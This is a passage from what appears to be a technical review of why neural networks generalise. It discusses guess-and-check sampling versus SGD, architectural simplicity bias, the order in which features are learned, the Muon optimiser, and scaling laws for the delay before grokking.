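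where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they fit $S$ at all. This is how often $f$ would appear among random networks that fit the data.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) possible functions. They trained the network with SGD a million times, stopping each run at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy. Random weights would never fit 10,000 images in practice, so they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

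The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for each of these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the inductive bias.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some test images were much harder than others, and errors on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is close to a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same digits will therefore also assign similar probabilities to whole functions, and many kinds of classifier might misclassify the same badly written digits.

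The Gaussian process also approximates a real network imperfectly, because its features are fixed and it leaves out feature learning. Mingard and colleagues showed that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar functions. They sampled the infinite-width version of training in the kernel regime, which had an average error of 1.69%, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

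### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the infinite-width approximation by sampling networks directly. Their "guess and check" method draws random weights until a network fits the training data. They tested it with LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on two-class image tasks with 2 to 32 training examples, and found test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly.

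This comparison paired networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights. In slides for a talk about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does much better without this matching, because most guess-and-check networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the initial weights uniformly between $-1$ and 1, which is larger than usual. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks for each method:

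| Method | Initial or random weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard, smaller scale | 96.3% |

Large weights produce large logits, so the loss and its gradient are already tiny when the network first classifies every training image correctly, and SGD nearly stops. With smaller weights, SGD continues and moves the decision boundary further from the training images, much as the margin theorems suggest. Smaller weights do not help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change which class it predicts.

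Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and test accuracy improved in almost all cases. So for this task, most of the volume of weights that fit the training data belongs to networks that generalise worse than the ones SGD reaches. But the architecture still matters a great deal. Without training, the random networks reached a test accuracy 32.8 percentage points above chance, compared with 46.3 for well-initialised SGD.

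### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Making them wider improved SGD but left guess and check about the same, and the chance that a random network fits the data did not change. They therefore attribute the gain from width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse, while SGD got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and they expect it can help random networks too, given enough data.

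Matrix factorisation, the method of completing matrices described in the previous section, follows a different pattern. In 2025, theorists proved that guess and check generalises worse as the factors get wider, but better as the number of factors grows. They believe the result on width is the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent.

| Change | Image classification (Peleg and Hein) | Matrix factorisation |
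|---|---|---|
| More width | Guess and check unchanged, SGD better | Guess and check worse |
| More depth | Guess and check worse, SGD worse or unchanged | Guess and check better |

In both studies, random sampling does not benefit from greater width, and gradient descent has an advantage in wide networks. The studies differ on whether width harms random sampling, and they report opposite effects of depth.

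The tasks probably explain much of this. Each entry in a product of two random matrices is a sum of random terms, and the number of terms equals the width of the factors. When the width is large, the entries behave like independent random numbers, so matching the known entries gives no information about the missing ones. A wide random image network still produces similar outputs for similar images, so fitting the training images helps predict its outputs on new ones.

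Multiplying more random matrices together, as a deeper network does, pushes their product towards low rank. For two-by-two matrices of normally distributed numbers, each extra factor roughly doubles the ratio of the product's larger singular value to its smaller one, so after ten factors the ratio is typically around a thousand. The tendency towards low rank helps when the matrix to be completed has low rank. In a classifier, a similar effect could make a deep random network give almost the same answer to every image, so it would fail to separate two classes. Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks fit the training data less often. They take this as a sign that the networks compute more complex functions, but they also note that random networks can be biased towards constant answers, which would also make a fit rarer.

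Wide random networks can still generalise if there is enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit $n$ examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, would explain the data. They prove that, with high probability, the large network's error is at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

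ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of inputs and outputs. The proof works by counting the many ways of building the small network into the large one. These take up so much volume that they outweigh the weights that fit the data but generalise badly. Doubling $W$ doubles this bound, whereas it roughly quadruples the number of weights. So the penalty for choosing too large a network is fairly mild, but the number of examples must still grow with the width.

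The theorem also covers wrong labels, which the random network must fit along with the correct ones. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the bound can be no better than about $W\epsilon$. If we ignore constants, the theorem guarantees nothing for a network of width 100 once 1% of the labels are wrong.

### Designing the preference away

If the preference comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change how well networks generalise after training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), using the Boolean functions of seven inputs. They used ten-layer tanh networks and varied the scale $\sigma_w$ of the random weights from 1 to 8. Larger random weights make tanh networks compute more complicated functions, but in ReLU networks the scale hardly affects how complicated the functions are.

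Each network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. For simple targets, networks that started at $\sigma_w = 8$ made many more errors than those that started at $\sigma_w = 1$. For very complicated targets, both did badly. The function that the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks found most often was usually simpler than the target, while the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks usually found functions more complicated than the target.

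The $\sigma_w = 8$ networks still strongly preferred simplicity, with random weights giving the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and random networks produce simple and complicated functions about equally often. This is roughly what happened at $\sigma_w = 1$. If each extra bit cut the probability by only 40%, the total probability at each complexity would grow by a factor of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ per bit, or about 80 million over 100 bits.

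Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. When they raised the weight scale or added layers to tanh networks, test error rose on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

This experiment is hard to interpret because the scale of the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, as the kernel regime and the CIFAR-10 experiment by Das and colleagues show. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this problem for the Boolean task with a calculation that involves no training. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training set. The result predicted reasonably well the complexity of the functions SGD found at both $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$. They could not do the same calculation for images.

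Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of an architecture that produce the preference. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in several ways, including frequency and compressibility. These measures largely agreed:

| Component | Effect on the functions of random networks |
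|---|---|
| ReLU units | Simple at every depth and weight scale tested |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Much more complex with greater depth or larger weights |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer | Weight scale no longer matters |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Simple at any depth, for all the units tested |
| Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do | More complex, especially with depth and large weights |
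| Greater width | No effect |

They also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its weights the coefficients of a Fourier series. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it barely generalised. Guess and check did not work with it either, so the success of guess and check with ordinary networks depends on their architecture.

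Teney and colleagues also trained networks on targets for which a preference for simple functions is a handicap, using three versions of a classification task based on modular addition. ReLU networks reached perfect training accuracy but generalised only on the version with the lowest frequency. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three once their signals were scaled up by the right amount. Still other activation functions failed at every scale, so matching the complexity of the target is not sufficient for generalisation.

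Transformers show similar effects. Teney and colleagues generated text from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 and found it fairly compressible. The text was more compressible with ReLU units and less compressible with tanh or sine units.

### Beyond 32 examples

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network gets each binary label right half the time, independently of the others, it fits $n$ examples with probability $1/2^n$. Fitting 32 examples would take about 4.3 billion draws on average, or a little over an hour at a million draws per second. Fitting 64 examples at the same rate would take more than 500,000 years. With ten classes and a one-in-ten chance of getting each label right, fitting ten examples would take ten billion draws on average.

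Generalisation reduces the number of random draws needed to fit a training set, but not by enough to make sampling practical. Among random networks that fit the first $n-1$ examples, the share that also get the next one right is, on average, their test accuracy. Even if that share were 90% at every step, fitting 600 examples would take about $3 \times 10^{27}$ draws.

The volume hypothesis can be true even if random networks almost never fit the data. It compares the volumes of different solutions with each other, and, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out, it makes no prediction about how their absolute volume changes as the dataset grows. A theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use makes this concrete. For $m$ training examples, the average error $\epsilon$ of random networks that fit them satisfies

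$$-\ln(1 - \epsilon) \leq \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m - 1}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training set. Suppose $m = 1{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$ and random weights fit the data with probability $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Nobody could find such a network by guessing, yet the theorem guarantees an average error of at most 10.5%.

To study larger training sets, researchers have to estimate volumes indirectly. Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights could only be $+1$ or $-1$, so volume is the number of possible weight settings. Their algorithm takes a random walk through these settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The more settings a combination has, the more strongly the algorithm must avoid it to visit all combinations equally,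 so the strength of avoidance gives an estimate of the number of settings. They applied it to three small networks that sorted images into ten classes, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This could explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD with 16 images, while Yang and colleagues, using more data, found that typical low-loss weights often generalised as well as SGD's or better.

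Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied networks as large as Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated the chance of randomly drawing weights close to Pythia's trained ones, with nearly the same behaviour, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Overfitted networks occupied smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalised well, as the volume hypothesis predicts. However, the method measures only the region around one set of weights and tends to underestimate its size. Many other regions may compute the same function, so the estimate does not give the total volume.

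There is good evidence that common architectures favour simple functions before any training, and that this bias alone takes small networks well above chance on easy tasks. SGD adds a substantial further gain when there are only a few dozen examples, but it is less certain that this gain becomes unimportant with more data. Pakman and colleagues' trend stops at 600 images and comes from small networks with two-valued weights. We would also expect the gap between SGD and random sampling to narrow somewhat whatever the cause, because any two methods that learn a task well approach the same maximum accuracy.

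Even if random networks matched SGD at full scale, that would show only that the architecture is enough for good generalisation. SGD might still reach its solutions for other reasons, since it follows a path from its starting point rather than sampling from all the weights that fit the training data. This matters for delayed generalisation because comparing the volumes of the memorising and generalising solutions might indicate which is more common, but can't determine how long training takes to get from one to the other.

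## Training experiments on what networks learn first

To see what a network learns first, researchers test it repeatedly as it trains, or train it on data in which they know exactly which features predict the label. Most of these experiments use images or synthetic data, and many support the order claim, that networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. Random sampling can't show this order because it involves no training.

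### Shared patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% to 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had therefore learned patterns that many images share before they memorised individual exceptions.

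Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned function was. For each held-out image, they searched for an almost identical one, differing by at most 0.3 in any pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, that the network classified differently. The share of images with such a neighbour indicates how densely the decision boundaries run through the data. This share grew during training, and grew sharply when the networks moved on to fitting the random labels.

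One explanation, from the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), is that gradients from shared patterns add up while those from noisy examples tend to cancel. Suppose each of 100 images pushes a weight by one unit. If they share a pattern, the total push is 100. If their labels are random, roughly half push in each direction, and the total is typically about 10.

The networks learned shared patterns first but still memorised the noise later. Dropout, a regulariser that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, slowed memorisation of random labels with little effect on accuracy on real data.

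### A linear classifier comes first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues tried to identify the patterns networks learn first by comparing networks during training with linear classifiers. Three of the tasks were to distinguish digits 0–4 from 5–9, animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. The fourth was a synthetic task based on a sine wave.

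Equal accuracy would not show that a network had learned the same thing as a linear classifier, since the two could be right about different images. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore used mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. With $F$ for the network's answers, $L$ for the linear classifier's and $Y$ for the labels, they defined

$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L)$$

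The last term measures how much information the network's answers add about the labels once the linear classifier's answers are known. If the two always agree, that term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. If each is right 80% of the time but their mistakes are independent, the linear classifier explains only about 34% of it.

Early in training, the linear classifier explained most of the networks' performance. On the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, it explained 80% of the network's performance when the two were equally accurate, compared with 31% for a random classifier equally informative about the labels. The 80% may be somewhat too high, because several linear classifiers did equally well on this task and Nakkiran and colleagues picked the one that best fitted the network. On the other tasks, they used the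 best linear classifier for the data.

The networks later outperformed the linear classifier, but $\mu$ stayed level even when training continued until they fitted every example. So they kept what they had learned first, which may help explain why fitting the last few examples did little harm.

Other researchers found a similar order with other measures of simplicity. In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to fit sums of sine waves, and the networks fitted the low frequencies first, as one would expect from the kernel argument. In 2023, Refinetti and colleagues found that networks first use simple statistics of their inputs, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later use more complicated ones.

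### When a network ignores the complex feature

The networks in these experiments learned useful simple patterns and then more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah and colleagues, covers cases where networks learned only the simple patterns. Its synthetic data have two kinds of feature. A linear feature is negative for one class and positive for the other, so one threshold separates them. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so separating five bands takes four thresholds. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to get the best possible accuracy from it.

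The scrambling test described earlier used datasets of this kind, such as one with a linear feature and 49 five-band features. The networks relied on the linear feature alone even with 249 complex features. But when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex features, so these were not too hard to learn.

Relying on one feature makes a network fragile. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all $d$ features would have a margin of order $\sqrt{d}$. Ignoring constants, this is about seven times the margin from a single feature when $d = 50$. Small changes to the linear feature alone changed the trained networks' predictions. Shah and colleagues also proved, for a two-layer ReLU network and a simplified dataset, that gradient descent puts far more weight on the linear feature than on a three-band one, even when the linear feature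 has a much smaller margin.

For a test closer to real images, the researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified the collages perfectly, even after the researchers scrambled the photographs. When they scrambled the digits instead, the networks' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about the level of guessing. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

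The bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature with seven-band features that always predicted the label correctly. They made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%. Six networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training set but only 94.0% to 94.9% on the test set, and still did not use the seven-band features. They had apparently memorised many of the training examples that the linear feature misclassified.

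These results describe networks after fairly short training. By default, Shah and colleagues stopped after 500 epochs or once the loss fell below 0.01, but margins can keep growing slowly for far longer. Their theorem covers a fixed number of steps with a loss that falls to zero on an example once the network classifies it confidently enough. The networks might therefore have learned to use some of the complex features if they had been trained much longer with cross-entropy.

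It is also unclear how often natural data contain such a sharp choice. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had relied on partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition of a feature.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will abandon a simple feature for a complex one. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ examples to someone who already has the inputs. You could first send a model $p$ that predicts the labels, then whatever extra information is needed to correct its predictions. Apart from a cost that is the same for every model, the expected length of the message is

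$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per label that its imperfect predictions waste.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and uses 0.5 extra bits to encode each label, while a more accurate model takes 1,100 bits to describe and uses 0.1 extra bits per label. The shortcut gives the shorter total encoding of model and labels until there are 2,500 examples, after which the accurate model does. Marty and colleagues predict that trained networks will switch from the shortcut to the accurate model at about the same number of examples.

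One experiment used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether each digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape.

In another version, more data led networks away from shape. Random errors in the labels meant that shape could predict only 85% of them. Colour matched the label in half of the images and was reversed in the other half, so it was useless alone. But each image also had a small watermark that showed which half it came from, so a network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could use colour to predict every label. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with much more they switched to combining colour with the watermarks, which is less reliable because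 it would fail on images with new watermarks.

Marty and colleagues then varied the noise and the number of watermarks. They found each actual switching point by shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

The theory takes part of its answer from training itself. To estimate $L(p)$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one feature at a time and added up their extra loss before they had learned it:

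$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the model trained on the examples before the $i$-th, and $p_N$ is the final model. A feature counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory can therefore predict which features a network will use, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. The tests used only a small network trained with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and features that were easy to separate.

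The results of Shah and colleagues are harder for this theory to explain. Their networks kept using a feature with 95% accuracy although they had enough data to learn perfectly accurate ones. If the theory is right, the networks should switch to those features when the training set is large enough, which a larger version of the experiment could test.

### Which image tasks benefit

Simplicity bias can also help in one image task and hurt in another. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They strengthened or weakened the models' bias by changing the smoothness of the activation function or the scale of the normalisation layers.

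Researchers measured the bias by blending pairs of images one frequency band at a time and recording how much the model's logits changed. On this measure, a model with a stronger simplicity bias responds more to broad, gradual variation relative to fine detail. In one fine-tuned version of CLIP, smoother activation functions raised the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on total changes in output, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

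After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on images from a different source than the training data. They also better resisted adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors) that were made for another model, but models with a weaker bias better resisted attacks aimed directly at them.

The result for direct attacks fits the suggestion by Shah and colleagues that simplicity bias makes networks fragile. But the result for images from a different source goes against their suggestion that simplicity bias explains poor performance when the data change. However, the two studies measure simplicity differently, and a low-frequency feature may be more reliable than the shortcuts Shah and colleagues had in mind. Changing the activation function or normalisation may also affect performance for reasons other than simplicity.

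### People and networks given the same lessons

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of lessons can help learners move beyond a simple rule they adopt too readily. They had 207 people learn to sort cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs had three features with two values each, giving eight kinds. One feature gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two, so learners had to find both a rule and its exceptions.

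Each person saw 240 bugs and received feedback after every answer. Some saw rule-following bugs first, with exceptions added gradually. Others saw a steady mixture, or began with many exceptions that became rarer. For each person, Rubruck and colleagues trained a two-layer network on exactly the same sequence. They then worked out which strategy best matched each learner's answers in a final test:

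| Order of examples | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Steady mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions removed gradually | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

With the steady mixture, both people and networks at first scored below chance on the exceptions because they applied the rule to those bugs too. Networks typically took 48 examples to reach 60% accuracy on rule-following bugs and 144 to reach it on exceptions.

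The networks match people closely partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match average human accuracy. However, gradually adding exceptions improved the networks' accuracy on them in 34 of 35 combinations of learning rate and noise. This benefit also remained when every network finished training on an identical block of mixed examples. The harm from gradually removing exceptions disappeared in that test, so it was mostly due to what the networks had seen last.

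Rubruck and colleagues propose that learning a simple rule compresses a network's internal features, so that differences irrelevant to the rule nearly vanish. This would weaken the gradients that could restore those differences, and a run of exceptions would help to strengthen them. To test this, they first trained networks on a different task that required either one feature or a combination of two. The one-feature task left the networks with essentially one-dimensional internal features. Adding exceptions gradually then improved accuracy on those exceptions by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 after the two-feature task. When they froze the hidden layer so that its features could not change, the benefit was about 11 points in both cases.

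A second experiment with 1,027 people had a similar result. After the one-feature task, gradually adding exceptions raised the share who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8%. After the two-feature task, it raised the share from 51.4% to 73.4%. Rubruck and colleagues did not measure brain activity, so the evidence for compression in people is indirect, coming from their answers and reaction times.

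They describe some networks as trapped in the simple rule, but each network in the first experiment trained for only 240 steps, too few to tell a trapped network from one that was learning slowly.

### Changing the optimiser

The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study Muon, a fast optimiser that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon treats the gradient for each weight matrix as a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength. Writing this combination as $G = USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the strengths, an idealised Muon step drops $S$:

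$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$$

If the gradient has strength 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, gradient descent moves 400 times as far in the first, whereas an idealised Muon step moves equally far in both. The actual Muon optimiser approximates this step and adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates.

This changes the order of learning in the two-layer linear network described earlier, where each mode has weights $a$ and $b$ and the network has learned it when $ab = s$. Under idealised Muon, both weights grow at a constant rate until they reach that point. Starting from almost zero, $a = b = t$, so the mode's strength is $t^2$ and the network finishes learning it at $t = \sqrt{s}$. All modes grow at the same speed, and the weakest finish first. These are the times at which each method has half learned a mode, with gradient descent starting from $u_0 = 0.001$:

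| Strength of the mode | Gradient descent | Idealised Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.22 |

Times are not comparable between the two methods, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Both methods reach the same solution but finish the modes in opposite orders, which would matter if training stopped early. If the weakest mode is noise, gradient descent at $t = 10$ has learned the two stronger modes and only about 7% of the noise, whereas idealised Muon learns all the noise before it finishes either of the others.

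For a nonlinear test, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the label. They then tested trained networks on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different answers. Networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit, while those trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. But when the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel.

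This result also shows that SGD does not always favour the rule that uses the fewest inputs. Reading one pixel uses fewer inputs than recognising a digit, but at the original brightness the digit was the stronger signal.

Another task tested whether networks learn one shared rule or many separate ones. A linear network received numbers from seven sources, each with its own encoding, and had to give the same kind of answer at any of seven outputs. It was trained on only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs. SGD and idealised Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only SGD's solution worked on the other 35. In gradient descent, a shared solution grows faster because many pairs contribute to its gradient. Muon's equal-sized steps remove this advantage.

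The order in which a network learns does not by itself determine the final solution. In the earlier linear network, both optimisers were converging on the same best function, so the order made no difference to the final result. In the task with seven sources, many functions fitted the training data, and the path affected which one the network reached. To find out which solution training reached, researchers have to test the final network, including on inputs on which the possible solutions differ.

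Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Starting at 1 with steps of 3, for example, the sequence is 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test used steps of −2. The network trained with SGD did nearly as well on the new step as on steps of 2, while networks trained with Muon or Adam did poorly. But SGD's network also failed when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added normalisation or added the ordinary hidden layers that most transformers have between their attention layers, so it is uncertain whether SGD would have the same advantage in a full-sized language model.

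## When delayed generalisation occurs: experiments on small tasks

The same kind of network can generalise late, immediately or never on the same task, depending on how much data it has, how large it is and how it is trained. Most of the evidence comes from tables small enough to train on hundreds of times with different settings.

### The first report

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries of tables like the one for modular addition. Each transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the input symbols. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could only learn how the numbers were related from the table entries.

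Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Modular division reverses modular multiplication. With $p = 7$, for example, dividing 5 by 4 gives 3, because $4 \times 3 = 12$ leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. The network trained on half of the table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect before step 1,000, but its test accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. Anyone who stopped training when the test loss stopped improving, as is common practice, would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

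This run used the Adam optimiser without weight decay because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used strong weight decay and lasted 100,000 steps.

The delay typically occurred only when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Power and colleagues measured the effect of training set size on $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the task is to name the result of doing two rearrangements in a row. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the full table of results, removing another 1% of the table raised the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. If each 1% removed adds 45%, going from 30% of the table to 25% makes generalisation take about 6.4 times as long. The time needed to fit the training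 set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

They also compared training methods on $S_5$. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights towards their initial values instead of zero also helped, but less, so a preference for small weights probably explains only part of the benefit. Adding noise to training helped too. The learning rate had to be within a roughly tenfold range for the network to generalise.

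The networks needed much more data to generalise on some operations than on others. Operations whose answer stays the same when the two inputs are swapped tended to need less data than similar ones without this symmetry. The networks learned a rule that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even, but they never generalised on $x^3 + xy^2 + y \bmod 97$, even when trained on 95% of the table. Like sparse parity, this rule is short to write down but hard for networks to learn.

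### A formula for the time to generalise

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried to predict when generalisation begins. The experiment covered 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of these, 28 runs became unstable, and 297 of the other 356 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those 297, the best-fitting power law for the time to reach 95% was

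$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where $H$ is the number of units in each hidden layer, $D$ is the share of the table used for training, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay.

| Setting | Range tested | Exponent | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 128 to 512 | −0.27 ± 0.10 | 1.2 times faster |
| Share of the table | 30% to 97% | −2.04 ± 0.12 | 4.1 times faster |
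| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.4 times faster |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | −0.64 ± 0.05 | 1.6 times faster |

The law explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. Adding a term for the task and terms for how the settings interact raises this to 82%. For example, weight decay matters less when the network trains on more of the table.

To see how the law works, take a network of width 512 that trains on half of the addition table, with learning rate 0.01 and weight decay 0.3. It generalised after 1,360 steps on average. If the width falls to 128 and the share of the table to 30%, the law predicts that the time will grow by a factor of

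$$\left(\frac{512}{128}\right)^{0.27} \times \left(\frac{0.5}{0.3}\right)^{2.04} \approx 1.45 \times 2.84 \approx 4.1$$

which gives about 5,600 steps. The measured average was 5,660.

Other predictions are much less accurate. A division network of width 256 took 860 steps with half the table and weight decay 1. With 30% of the table and weight decay 0.3, the law predicts about 5,300 steps, but the network took 11,060. Both examples use settings from the experiment that produced the law, so they test its fit rather than its ability to forecast. When Kataria left out one value of a setting and predicted those runs from the rest, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and a tenth of them were off by more than a factor of 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting.

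Outside the tested range, the law can fail badly. It implies that going from 30% of the table to 29% makes generalisation take 7% longer, whereas Power and colleagues found that it took 40% to 50% longer on $S_5$, though with a different task and architecture. A power law also predicts a finite time for every training set, so it cannot describe a minimum amount of data below which a network never generalises.

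The exponent for weight decay may also be too small, because the fit excluded runs that did not generalise within the 150,000-step limit. At the weakest setting, 0.1, fewer than 60% of the runs generalised in time, so the fit underestimates how much weak weight decay delays generalisation.

Other experiments found a stronger effect. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers and measured the delay from memorisation rather than from the start of training. The delay was roughly proportional to $\eta^{-1.02}\lambda^{-1.26}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, with an uncertainty of 0.21 in the exponent of $\lambda$. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an exponent of −1.02 for weight decay, also in one-layer transformers. If the exponents for learning rate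 and weight decay are both close to −1, halving either one roughly doubles the delay.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) supports this with 1,890 transformers trained by plain gradient descent on addition modulo 23. The fitted boundary between networks that only memorised and those that went on to generalise is $\eta = A/\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $A$ is a constant. Which side of the boundary a network falls on therefore depends on the product $\eta\lambda$. The median time to reach 80% test accuracy was about $0.92/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 9,200 steps for a learning rate of 1 and weight decay of 0.0001.

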